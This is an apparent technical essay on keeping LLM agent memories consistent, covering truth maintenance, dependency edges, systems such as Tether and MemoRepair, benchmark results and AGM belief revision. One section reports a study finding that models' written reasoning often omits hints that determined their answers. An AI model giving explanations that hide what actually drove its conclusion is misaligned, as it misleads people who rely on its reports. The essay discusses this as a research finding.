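Inferring edges later lets the system connect records from different sessions, including old ones that cite nothing. When a later observation arrives, *TRACE* (2026) scans broadly for earlier statements that the observation might undermine, then has a second model call check each pair against the original text. For example, a later discussion of train travel should leave an existing itinerary unchanged, while a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. Both steps rely on model judgment, and *TRACE* is not guaranteed to find every implicit dependency. This approach also uses more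 tokens and time. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and took 92 seconds per case.

A sensible design would combine these methods. Tools would declare the edges they can, the writer would cite record identifiers whenever it stores an inference, and a background process would look for edges where a conclusion has none. Each edge should record its source, so that the agent can trust a background process's guess less than an entry in a tool's log. The source could go in the "informant" field that a justification in Forbus and de Kleer's system holds alongside the conclusion and its grounds. This field explains the inference and has no effect on the labels.

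### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When the writer cites A and B for C, it may not have used them. Language models can give plausible reasons that leave out what determined their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with added hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time; for DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and the hints were planted deliberately, so the figures do not carry over directly to memory writers. But they show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its conclusion.

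For a memory store, though, how the model reached a conclusion matters less than whether the cited records support it. Suppose the model knew from training that 13 June is a public holiday in Lisbon, concluded from this that Ana was off, and cited B only because B was in its context window. The edge from B misdescribes the model's reasoning, but A and B do establish C, so the store can use the justification. Harm comes from citing a record that does not support the conclusion, which can cause over-invalidation, and from omitting a premise the conclusion needs, which causes under-invalidation. A checker can often detect an irrelevant citation by reading the cited record and the conclusion. An omission is harder to find because the missing premise may be anywhere in the store, or not in it at all.

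Even accurate citations can be incomplete. Xu and colleagues also tested a version of their memory in which the writer of each item cited groups of records, such as message threads, and the item was re-derived when something in those groups changed. This version missed records that became relevant later. Suppose an item lists important contacts, defined as people with at least a set number of recent meetings. The writer can cite the meetings of everyone on the list, but when a new person reaches the required number, the list becomes wrong even though none of the cited meetings has changed.

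The list also depended on there being no other qualifying meetings, and citations can't record an absence. A justification can record it in an out-list, which names the nodes that must stay OUT. Here the out-list could include "someone else has met the requirement", and the system would check that node whenever a meeting was added to the calendar. But the model would have to state this condition when it stored the list, and it has no reason to do so if it is asked only to cite its sources.

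StateGraph's counterfactual question avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns what the evidence supports, not how the model arrived at its answer. But the model still has to work out the effect of the change correctly. A more direct test would remove A from the input, run the writer again and check whether it still produces C. This requires an extra call for every premise, and it can mislead. With B removed, a model that can recall the Lisbon holiday might well produce C again. The test would then suggest that C never depended on B, even though no other record in the store supports C.

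## Withdrawing what has lost its support

Once a store holds justifications, ordinary code can compute which records to withdraw when a premise fails. Forbus and de Kleer give the standard procedure for a JTMS. In Ana's case, A, B and D are assumptions that the agent can switch off, and C and E are conclusions.

### Relabelling C and E

The JTMS relies on only one of C's two justifications at a time and marks it as the supporting justification. Suppose this is the one from A and B together, not the one from D.

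When Ana moves, the agent retracts A. The JTMS labels A OUT, then every node whose supporting justification contains A, then every node that relied on one of those, and so on. C and then E go OUT, even though D is still IN. The JTMS looks for other support only after this withdrawal has finished. It finds that D justifies C, so it labels C IN again, and then E. If Ana later cancels her leave, the agent retracts D. C and E go OUT again and stay OUT because the JTMS finds no other support for them.

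| Stage | A | B | D | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | IN | IN | IN | IN, from A and B | IN |
| A retracted, withdrawal finished | OUT | IN | IN | OUT | OUT |
| Search for other support finished | OUT | IN | IN | IN, from D | IN |
| D retracted, withdrawal finished | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| Search for other support finished | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT | OUT |

If the JTMS had relied on D from the start, retracting A would have changed no other label, and the result would have been the same. The order in which justifications arrive affects which explanation the JTMS gives for a belief, but never whether the belief is IN. StateGraph does not guarantee this, because the type of each edge depends on what the store held when the model tested that edge.

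In the second row of the table, C and E are both briefly OUT, and a process that read the store then might cancel a flight that Ana still wants. Forbus and de Kleer warn that no other process can safely use their JTMS in the middle of an operation. An agent with background processes therefore needs to lock the store during relabelling.

### Beliefs that support only each other

Taking C and E out before putting them back looks wasteful, but it guards against errors when beliefs support each other in a circle. Those errors can occur if the system looks for another justification as soon as one fails and leaves the node IN if it finds one.

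Agents can easily create such circles because they read their own notes. Suppose the store never held D. The agent concludes C from A and B, and plans the flight. Weeks later, the reader retrieves only the plan and infers E, that Ana must be off work on 13 June, since she is flying that day. The writer then stores E as a second justification for C. When Ana moves, C loses its support from A but keeps its support from E, so the shortcut leaves C IN, and E stays IN because C does. The agent would go on believing both, whatever Ana said about her office.

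The full procedure marks both C and E OUT before the search begins. Each can return only after the other has, so neither returns.

The requirement behind this is well-founded support. A node has it if there is a list of justifications, ending with one for that node, in which each justification uses only switched-on assumptions and nodes justified earlier in the list, and no node is justified more than once. With D in the store, the list for C has one step. The circle has no such list because none of its justifications can come first. StateGraph's check for other support has a similar safeguard.

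### From a contradiction back to its sources

So far the failed premise has been known, but often the agent detects only that some records conflict. Suppose the store holds A, P and the assumption that Ana works at only one office. The problem solver reports that these three together yield a contradiction, which is given its own node. When that node goes IN, the JTMS traces its supporting justifications back to assumptions and returns the three as candidates for withdrawal.

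This is the basis of dependency-directed backtracking, with which a program does not have to undo its choices one by one, starting with the latest. Stallman and Sussman, in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, used it in a program that analysed electronic circuits. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, presented it as a method for any domain.

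In a search problem, the program typically drops the most recent of the assumptions that the trace returns, and it loses little because those assumptions are its own guesses. In an agent's memory, the most recent one is often the new information, so the same rule would discard P and keep the belief that Ana is in Lisbon. Tracing works well for finding which beliefs an agent might drop, but choosing among them requires another criterion, such as entrenchment.

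The trace can also be incomplete, because it follows only one justification per node. Suppose Ana's manager writes that she will be at work on 13 June, which contradicts C. The trace leads to A and B. If the agent drops B, C regains support through D and the contradiction returns, so the agent needs a second trace to find D. Forbus and de Kleer point out that a node can have exponentially many such explanations, so removing a contradiction may itself require a search.

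The agent may also need to restore an assumption it dropped. If P turns out to concern a different Ana, nothing conflicts with A any more. Forbus and de Kleer include a routine that retries each default and restores it if no contradiction follows.

### When the news and the memory never meet

A JTMS works on the whole store at once, but the parts of an agent that write and read memory receive only what a search returns. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, by Wang and colleagues (not the StateGraph group), examines the consequences of this limit. The paper's agent publishes software and other products, and remembers which ones have passed verification so that it doesn't have to check them again.

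In one simulated history, the user pastes a record showing that a library called grouse depends on a model, and the model on a signing key called onyx. The agent checks all three and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. All the agent's records were true when it wrote them, but its memory search returns the passing verdict on grouse and nothing about onyx, so it publishes a library that no longer passes.

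A more capable reader would not solve this. Suppose two stores differ only in whether they record that onyx failed. If the search returns the same records from both, and none of them concerns onyx, the reader has identical input and must make the same decision. That decision will be wrong in one case, because grouse should be published in one and held back in the other. The reader can avoid this only by checking again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues call this the locality observation. It assumes that the system passes on each record exactly as stored, an assumption that their system, Tether, drops.

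Tether stores one-sentence facts and verdicts. Each verdict lists the exact versions of other objects that it depends on. The writer lists these dependencies when it records the verdict, because the relevant relations are often still in its context window. When the reader later needs some records, ordinary code follows the dependencies through the whole store. If anything a passing verdict depends on has failed, however many links away, the reader receives that verdict as unsettled. As a precaution, the same happens if the store mentions a newer version of anything in the chain. The reader never sees the dependencies, and the stored verdict doesn't change.

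Unlike a JTMS, Tether allows a verdict only one set of grounds and withdraws the verdict if any of them fails. This suits software, because a library with a revoked key fails however sound its other parts are. But Tether would wrongly present C as unsettled after Ana's move, even though D still supports it. This would do little harm if the agent then asked Ana, but an agent that treated "unsettled" as "false" would cancel her flight.

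### Tether on the FALLOUT benchmark

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates long conversation histories, and published results in October 2026. A simulated user writes the messages without being told the hypothesis. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and the notice names only the object that failed. Sometimes nobody reports the failure, and the agent discovers it through its own check.

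The main dataset has 60 simulated worlds, covering software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. Every memory system received the same histories. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with reasoning switched off and was told to reuse whatever was already established in memory. It could also run a check, which reported whether an object passed but not why. The middle column below covers the 1,364 objects that failed because of something they depended on.

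| Memory | Failing objects published (%) | Checks per object, all objects | Checks per object, unaffected objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Plain facts | 61.9 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Plain facts with global flush | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The plain-fact memory is Tether without the edges and the withdrawal, so those two features account for nearly all of the difference between its 844 unsafe publications and Tether's 4. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything, because it skipped checks on objects that no failure had affected.

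The results for plain facts fit the locality observation. When the window held nothing about the failed object and the agent relied on a stale verdict, it published 645 of 657 objects. But it also published 199 of 318 when the window held something about the failure. Giving both writer and reader the whole store reduced unsafe publication only to 25%. Missing records are therefore only part of the problem, at least for a model that answers without extended reasoning. A model that reasoned at length over the whole store might do much better.

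A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent hardly relied on them. With A-Mem, the window named the failed object in over 99% of the affected cases, but the agent rechecked most objects anyway. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to trust what memory showed, in a smaller dataset, it published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. Graphiti ends a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but revoking a key doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed.

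A global flush marks every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure, so it needs no edges. It was as safe as Tether downstream of a failure but took 32% more checks. FALLOUT probably understates the difference, because its failures come late and close together. If failures kept arriving, as they would in long use, the agent would end up checking nearly everything. A narrower flush, which covered only objects that shared a stored fact with the failed one, worked one link away (1.4% published) but missed about half of the failing objects further along. A search for records that resemble the news has the same weakness.

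Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still sound, always because a newer version of something had appeared. The agent has to recheck each of these verdicts every time it needs one, because passing a new check does not undo the withdrawal.

### Missing links and missed news

In the main dataset, the user states what an object depends on and asks for the object to be verified in the same message. Wang and colleagues also tried putting the two in separate messages.

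| When the user states the relation | Edges recovered (%) | Failing objects published (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| In an earlier session | 84.0 | 9.4 |
| In a later session | 65.8 | 22.1 |

The last figure rests on few worlds and is very uncertain, but the cause is clearly missing edges in the recorded chain. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when an edge was missing, compared with 1 of 370 when the chain was complete.

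When the relation came first, the writer recorded all 274 edges for which the search returned the relation, and none of the other 52. When the relation came later, the writer had to add an edge to an old verdict, but it often stored the relation as a separate fact instead. Its prompt called for updating a verdict when the verdict's standing changed, and a new relation doesn't change that standing, so part of the loss is due to the prompt. Storing the edges with the relations, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would remove the need to update the old verdict.

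Ana's case is like the separated sessions, and flushing is safer until the edges are nearly complete. In this dataset, the global flush let through none of the 451 failing objects, but it required 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 for Tether.

Weaker models can also leave edges and failures out of the record. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, the agent published 30.1% of the objects with a failure upstream when it used Tether, and 77.6% when it used plain facts. About half of the errors with Tether came from missing edges, and the rest came from failures that the writer never recorded. Qwen missed 22% of the failures that the user mentioned in passing, while gpt-6-luna missed 1.7%. For objects that had themselves failed, Qwen's error rate was higher with Tether (24.4%) than with plain facts (8.8%). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a stronger open-weight model, Tether's error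 rate on objects with a failure upstream fell to 0.6%.

Even a good writer can mishandle real security notices. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 advisories about software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, Tether published none of the affected dependents, while plain facts published 62%. When the user pasted the advisory while asking for something else, gpt-6-luna had to work out which stored versions fell within the advisory's range. It mostly failed, and both memories published about two thirds of the directly affected versions. Tether still withheld everything that depended on them, but only because of the precaution about newer versions. Without that precaution, it published 54% of those dependents.

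### Withdrawing at reading or at writing

A JTMS usually updates its labels whenever something changes, so later queries only have to look them up. Forbus and de Kleer recommend this when queries greatly outnumber retractions, and otherwise suggest working out a belief's status on request. They are concerned with computing time, which hardly matters here because Tether's pass over the edges takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

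A better reason for an agent to withdraw entries as it reads them is that its writer also reads the store and may misinterpret saved withdrawals. Wang and colleagues tried a version that saved each withdrawal in the record. The rate of unsafe publication rose from 0.3% to 2.0% downstream, and from 2.2% to 8.1% among objects that had themselves failed. Later writers treated the saved "unsettled" labels as things somebody had said, and in 53 cases changed them back to "passed". A designer who prefers to store labels should probably keep them in a separate table that the writer cannot edit.

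The system could also leave the verdicts unchanged and show the reader the records behind each one. This took fewer checks (0.56 per object), but the agent published 2.6% of the failing objects and each request used 55% more tokens. Withdrawing verdicts in code was more reliable than giving the model the evidence.

Whichever moment the designer chooses, marking a record as withdrawn is safer than deleting it. If Ana's move fell through, an agent that had deleted C would have to infer it again from A and B, which it might never retrieve together.

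### Repairing what was built on a withdrawn record

Withdrawing C does not correct a summary that already mentions Ana's day off or cancel a ticket that the agent has already bought. Two systems from 2026 handle such consequences, and both assume that each record identifies its sources.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the memory that several agents share somewhat like a database. A new record stays tentative until it passes a series of checks, and the system blocks irreversible actions while certain records are still tentative. When an agent retracts a record, the system follows the declared edges and handles each dependent record according to its type. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and lists actions to undo or, if they are irreversible, logs them as lasting effects. If A failed, the system would revoke C, set aside a summary of Ana's June, and note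 that someone should cancel the ticket. It would revoke C even with D in the store, because it does not check for other support. A revoked record cannot return.

Li and colleagues ran their code through 5.5 million states of a small store to check that every retraction reaches all declared dependents. The checks exposed a bug that left some dependents active after a batch of writes was cancelled. Removing the cascade lowered task success by about eleven percentage points on their own suite of 90 cases.

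The guarantee covers only declared links. In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without naming the source. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, including GPT-5.5, because the code had no link to inspect.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the two stages of a JTMS. The system first withdraws everything derived, directly or indirectly, from the failed record. It then tries to rebuild each item from what remains, and restores an item only if it passes validation and any rebuilt items it depends on have also been restored. With D in the store, the system could restore C and then the flight plan. It could not use C and E to restore each other, because it does not repair items that depend on each other.

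Rebuilding costs model calls, so the system chooses what is worth repairing. Item *i* has a value *w<sub>i</sub>* and a cost *c<sub>i</sub>*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the system repairs it and 0 if not. The system maximises

Σ (*w<sub>i</sub>* − *λc<sub>i</sub>*) *x<sub>i</sub>*, subject to *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>j</sub>* whenever item *i* needs item *j*,

where *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. C might not be worth rebuilding for its own sake, but the system would still rebuild it if E were valuable enough. A standard graph algorithm, minimum cut, solves this exactly.

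On two benchmarks of tool use and long tasks, Zhao and colleagues deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools behind them. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti kept serving between 70% and 92% of the affected items. MemoRepair served none, but its design guaranteed this because Zhao and colleagues gave it every dependency. Recovery is harder, and MemoRepair restored between 5% and 45% of the items it considered repairable, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. That was still over 90% of what attempting every repair achieved, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

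When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the edges at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Tether was far less sensitive. With 5% of its edges removed, the agent published 5.8% of the failing objects. The two measures differ, but chain length probably explains much of the gap. If an item is *d* links from the failed source along a single path, and each link is missing with probability *p*, the withdrawal fails to reach it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>. MemoRepair's figures fit this formula with *d* at about 19, while many of FALLOUT's objects are only one to three links away. An agent that keeps summarizing its own summaries will build long chains and so need a nearly perfect record of its edges.

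### The cost of keeping justifications

An earlier attempt to keep such records in a working agent failed because the overhead was too high. The attempt used Soar, a long-running architecture for agents that divide a task into subtasks, each with its own working memory. During a subtask, an agent may count the enemy aircraft in the area, for example, and store the number as an assumption. If one aircraft then leaves, the number is wrong, but a standard truth maintenance system won't retract an assumption on its own.

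*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes a version of Soar that recorded which facts from higher levels had led to each assumption in a subtask. An assumption could have several such justifications, so the program had to look for another before retracting the assumption. It also had to keep every replaced assumption in case a later retraction restored it. In a flight simulator, the agent took at least twice as long to run as before. Stored justifications kept accumulating throughout manoeuvres, some of which lasted minutes, and the researchers abandoned the method.

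The doubled running time is unlikely to recur in a language-model agent, because following edges takes far less time than a single model call. Tether's edges made up 11% of its store and added 21% to the writer's tokens. Accumulated justifications could still be a problem in a store that lasts for years, because a JTMS never discards them. Forbus and de Kleer warn that a program that often retracts facts will fill its database with irrelevant ones.

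Wray and Laird replaced the detailed records with a single list of grounds for each subtask, which grows as the subtask uses more facts. When anything on the list changes, Soar discards the whole subtask and restarts it if it is still needed. This also discards some sound conclusions, which the agent has to derive again.

An agent's memory could group its records in the same way, with one list of grounds for everything about Ana's June trip. The groups would have to be small to avoid the constant refreshing that Xu and colleagues saw with whole sources. A single trip depends on only a few facts, which seldom change. After Ana's move, the agent would plan the trip again from the current records, which include her leave, and keep the flight.

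## Choosing which belief to give up

Tracing a contradiction back to its sources shows the agent which beliefs might be wrong, but not which one to give up. Suppose the store holds A, B and D, and Ana's manager writes that she will be at work on 13 June. If the agent believes the manager, it must give up something else it believes, and several different retractions would restore consistency. *Belief Revision: An Introduction* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one entry must be wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Whoever removes the entry about European swans must also decide whether to keep a weaker version, such as that all European swans except this one are white.

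AGM theory narrows the choice with its postulates and describes procedures that satisfy them.

### The postulates

A belief set K contains every sentence that follows from it, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of K's consequences. Expanding K by a sentence φ gives K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). Contracting K by φ gives K ÷ φ, and revising it by φ gives K ∗ φ. The table shows the six basic postulates for revision and the recovery postulate for contraction, as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

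| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ | Revision adds nothing that φ and the old beliefs would not yield together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K ∗ φ = K + φ | If φ conflicts with nothing, the agent removes nothing. |
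| Consistency | K ∗ φ is consistent if φ is | The result contains no contradiction unless φ itself does. |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ | Giving up φ and then adding it again restores every old belief. |

Success is the most contested of the revision postulates because an agent that obeys it must believe every message it uses to revise its beliefs. If the memory store has no record that Ana works at only one office, P does not contradict A, and vacuity requires the agent to keep both.

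The six revision postulates are weaker than they seem. An agent satisfies all six even if it responds to any contradiction by discarding its entire belief set and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. A memory store that deleted everything else about Ana when she changed offices would therefore satisfy them, so a designer needs more than a proof that the postulates hold.

The Levi identity, K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ, defines revision in terms of contraction. To accept φ, the agent first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬φ, then adds φ. The difficult choices are all in the first step, the contraction.

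### Six ways to give up C

To accept the manager's message, the agent has to contract by C. Suppose its beliefs are A, B, D and two rules, "A and B imply C" and "D implies C". A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the sentence to be given up. Here C has two kernels, one containing A, B and the first rule, and the other containing D and the second rule. The agent has to drop at least one belief from each.

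A remainder is what is left when the agent drops no more than it has to. Formally, it is a subset that does not imply C, and that would imply C if any of the missing beliefs came back. With three ways to break one kernel and two ways to break the other, there are six remainders:

| | Drop D | Drop "D implies C" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop A | B and both rules | B, D, "A and B imply C" |
| Drop B | A and both rules | A, D, "A and B imply C" |
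| Drop "A and B imply C" | A, B, "D implies C" | A, B, D |

Partial meet contraction, the main construction of the 1985 paper, uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and keeps only the beliefs they share. If the function picks all six, the agent keeps nothing, because each belief is missing from at least one remainder. If it picks only one, the agent loses as little as possible. That works for a short list of records, but it works badly for logically closed sets because, as Gärdenfors explains, revising this way leaves the agent with an opinion on every question its language can express.

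In kernel contraction, an incision function selects at least one member of each kernel, and the agent drops every member selected. In this example the two methods allow the same results, but they can differ when kernels overlap. Dropping a shared member may break both kernels, but an incision function can also remove a second record that the agent could have kept.

If the designer protects the two rules, only two remainders are left, one without A and D and the other without B and D. Protecting rules is common, and Gärdenfors proposed keeping general laws over single facts because laws explain more. But it suits this case badly. The most likely explanation of the manager's message is that Ana has cancelled her leave and agreed to work although her office is closed, which makes her an exception to the rule about closures. An agent that protects that rule must doubt that Ana works in Lisbon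 or that the office is closed. Worse, if it drops A, meaning only to suspend judgement about it, and then adds "Ana is not off work on 13 June", its remaining beliefs imply that Ana does not work at the Lisbon office.

Rules therefore need different degrees of protection. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, borrows an example from a 1987 paper by Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith. The rule that an object can be in only one place is beyond doubt, but the rule that a room gets stuffy when something blocks the ventilation fails if a window is open. The rule "People are off work when their office is closed" also has exceptions.

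### How an ordering decides

Nebel attaches a priority to each stored sentence. If no two sentences share a priority, a simple procedure determines which ones to keep. It starts with an empty list, goes through the sentences from highest to lowest priority, and adds each one unless the list would then imply the sentence to be given up.

Suppose the rules rank highest, followed by B, A and D. The agent keeps both rules and B, but leaves out A and D because adding either would yield C. If the rule about closures instead ranks lowest, with D just above it, the agent keeps "D implies C", B and A, then rejects D and the rule about closures. This second ranking gives the more plausible reading of the manager's message.

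If the rules are protected and A and B rank equally, both remainders are equally good, and Nebel's method keeps only what follows from each of them. The agent would then believe that Ana works in Lisbon or the office is closed, without believing either one. A person can hold such a belief for a while, but it makes a poor memory record, so it would be better to ask Ana.

Gärdenfors and Makinson's version, epistemic entrenchment, ranks every sentence in the language, not just the stored ones. The ranking must be transitive. If φ implies ψ, ψ must rank at least as high as φ, because the agent can't give up ψ and keep φ. A conjunction ranks as high as its lower-ranked part. These conditions set a minimum rank for any inferred belief. In the first ordering above, C must rank at least as high as A, the lowest-ranked member of its stronger kernel.

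When the agent contracts by φ, it keeps an old belief ψ if "φ or ψ" is strictly more entrenched than φ. This roughly tests whether the agent has grounds for ψ that do not depend on φ. Gärdenfors reports a result by Hans Rott that allows a simpler test when the contraction is a step in a revision. The agent can then keep ψ if ψ itself is strictly more entrenched than φ, and the final revised belief set is the same.

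Representation theorems show that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic contraction postulates, including recovery, exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. It satisfies these six and two further postulates about conjunctions exactly when some entrenchment ordering generates it. An agent that obeys all eight therefore behaves as though it had an entrenchment ordering, even if nobody specified one.

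The theorems provide no basis for choosing one ordering over another, so an agent that trusts rumours above Ana's own statements can satisfy every postulate. As Almeida and Casals point out, AGM theory requires such preferences but offers little guidance on how to obtain them from users, data or experts.

### Short lists and closed sets

A belief set is infinite because it contains every logical consequence of its members. If it contains "Ana works at the Lisbon office", it also contains "Ana works at the Lisbon office or Charles Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". A memory store is much closer to a belief base, a finite list of sentences that the agent holds explicitly. Nebel (1994), in *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, ranks only the listed sentences because ranking every accepted sentence is computationally unrealistic.

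Bases also distinguish sentences that are stored separately from those that are only implied, which closed sets do not. Suppose one store contains A, B and the rule about closures, and another contains the same three sentences plus C. The same sentences follow from both, but if the agent gives up A, it loses C from the first store and keeps it in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar example in which two people hold the same beliefs in different ways and disagree after hearing the same news.

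An agent that saves C to memory as a plain sentence turns an inference into a basic belief, which then stays in memory even after everything that supported it is removed. Base revision gives the right answer only if the list contains nothing but premises, or if each inferred record is marked so that the program derives it again instead of treating it as given.

A belief base also remains usable when it becomes contradictory. A contradictory belief set that is closed under logical consequence contains every sentence, so the agent can't recover from it what it believed before. A base that contains A, P and "Ana works at only one office" still differs from every other contradictory base. The agent can therefore add P first and remove something afterwards, a procedure called external revision. Mem0's current algorithm also adds first, but it removes nothing afterwards.

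### The dispute over recovery

The recovery postulate was meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs. If someone stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it, they should regain their original beliefs. But the postulate gives strange results for other beliefs.

Suppose the agent learns that some of its notes about 13 June are unreliable and gives up C, and with it A and D. A colleague later mentions that Ana will be away that day. Recovery requires the agent to believe again that she booked leave and that she works in Lisbon, although the colleague mentioned neither. The closed set still contains "if C, then D", because that sentence follows from D and does not help to prove C, so a contraction that loses as little as possible keeps it. Adding C back therefore restores D.

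In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and later learns from a good source that Cleopatra did have a child. Learning this should not restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter.

Base contraction avoids the problem. If B and the two rules remain and the agent adds C, it believes C and nothing new about Ana's leave or office. Restoring a premise still restores what follows from it, so adding A would bring C back if the agent also had B and the rule. A different postulate, relevance, prevents needless loss by allowing the agent to drop a record only if that record helps to imply the sentence to be given up. Wiping the whole store would violate it.

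Removing recovery from the theory of closed sets has proved harder. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, the most plausible attempt according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, keeps a belief only if it ranks strictly above the one given up. Giving up one belief can therefore remove unrelated ones. A scholar who stops believing that her car is outside the house may also have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, unless that belief ranks higher. A memory store would do the same if, whenever it retracted a record, it also deleted every other record with an equal or lower confidence score.

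The dispute over recovery matters less when new information replaces old. Gärdenfors shows that a contraction can violate recovery and still produce, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all the revision postulates. Recovery makes a difference when a user withdraws a statement without replacing it.

### Reasons or least change

Truth maintenance and AGM theory reflect different views of what makes a belief acceptable. Truth maintenance reflects the foundations view, that an agent should hold a belief only while it has a reason for it. AGM theory reflects the coherence view, that an agent should keep its beliefs consistent and change as few as possible, regardless of where they came from.

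Gärdenfors argued for coherence in 1990, on the grounds that keeping track of reasons is "intellectually extremely costly" and seldom useful, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. He and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also cited experiments in which people forgot why they believed something and kept believing it after the evidence had been discredited. Gärdenfors added that an entrenchment ordering might already contain the information about reasons, which would make separate records unnecessary.

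Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, replied to each point. He argued that a program can be useful without imitating human forgetfulness, and that Gärdenfors had neither estimated how much work it takes to record reasons nor compared it with the work his own method requires. Doyle also argued that an ordering containing all the information in the reasons would need updating whenever the agent drew a new inference, so maintaining it would probably take at least as much work as recording the reasons.

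Doyle's reply about superfluous reasons applies to Ana's case. The best available definition counted one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always meant giving up the second. This works only when a belief has a single reason. D is a reason for C, but the definition doesn't count it as one, because C survives the loss of D as long as A and B remain. StateGraph's counterfactual question has the same limitation.

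Harman also objected that people may go on believing something until they have a special reason to stop. Doyle answered that a truth maintenance system can express this principle as a default, by giving each belief a justification with an empty in-list and "this belief has been directly challenged" in its out-list. Memory systems that change a record only when new text contradicts it already follow Harman's principle in effect.

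For an agent, I think Doyle makes the stronger case about whether recording justifications is worth the effort. Gärdenfors may have been right that people seldom need to withdraw a justification, but an assistant's notes concern bookings, addresses and software versions, which change often. The burden of keeping Tether's dependency records was small compared with the errors they prevented. The coherence view still offers a sensible policy for old records whose reasons nobody saved, and Doyle's default can implement it. The designer should give that default only to premises. If C had the default, it would stay in the store even after losing A, B and D, because nobody had challenged C directly.

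### Keeping the ordering up to date

The AGM postulates describe a single change, but an agent may revise its memory thousands of times. After each revision it needs an ordering for the next one, and the original postulates hardly constrain that ordering. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) showed in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that the postulates are too weak to prevent improper responses to a sequence of observations.

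Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more postulates. In the formulas, φ arrives first and ψ second.

| Condition | Requirement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ψ implies φ | (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = K ∗ ψ | More specific news makes the earlier news redundant. |
| ψ implies ¬φ | (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = K ∗ ψ | News that contradicts the earlier news cancels its effect. |
| K ∗ ψ implies φ | (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ implies φ | If ψ alone would lead the agent to believe φ, hearing φ first must not prevent this. |
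| K ∗ ψ does not imply ¬φ | (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ does not imply ¬φ | If ψ alone would not lead the agent to reject φ, hearing φ first must not cause this. |

The requirement about contradictory news can make an agent discard too much. Suppose a message says that Ana has moved to Porto and has a new phone number, and a later one says that she has not moved. If the agent treats the first message as a single sentence, the later message contradicts it, and the agent discards the phone number along with the move. Storing the two facts separately, as most memory writers do, avoids this.

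The four postulates still allow some strange behaviour, as Craig Boutilier's natural revision shows. It changes the ordering as little as possible, moving only the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top. Suppose the agent believes that Ana works in Lisbon and commutes by train, and has no view about where she would work if she drove. It then learns that she works in Porto. In the table, 1 is the most plausible.

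| Situation | At first | After "Porto", natural revision | After "Porto", ties broken in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, train | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Porto, train | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lisbon, car | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Porto, car | 3 | 3 | 3 |

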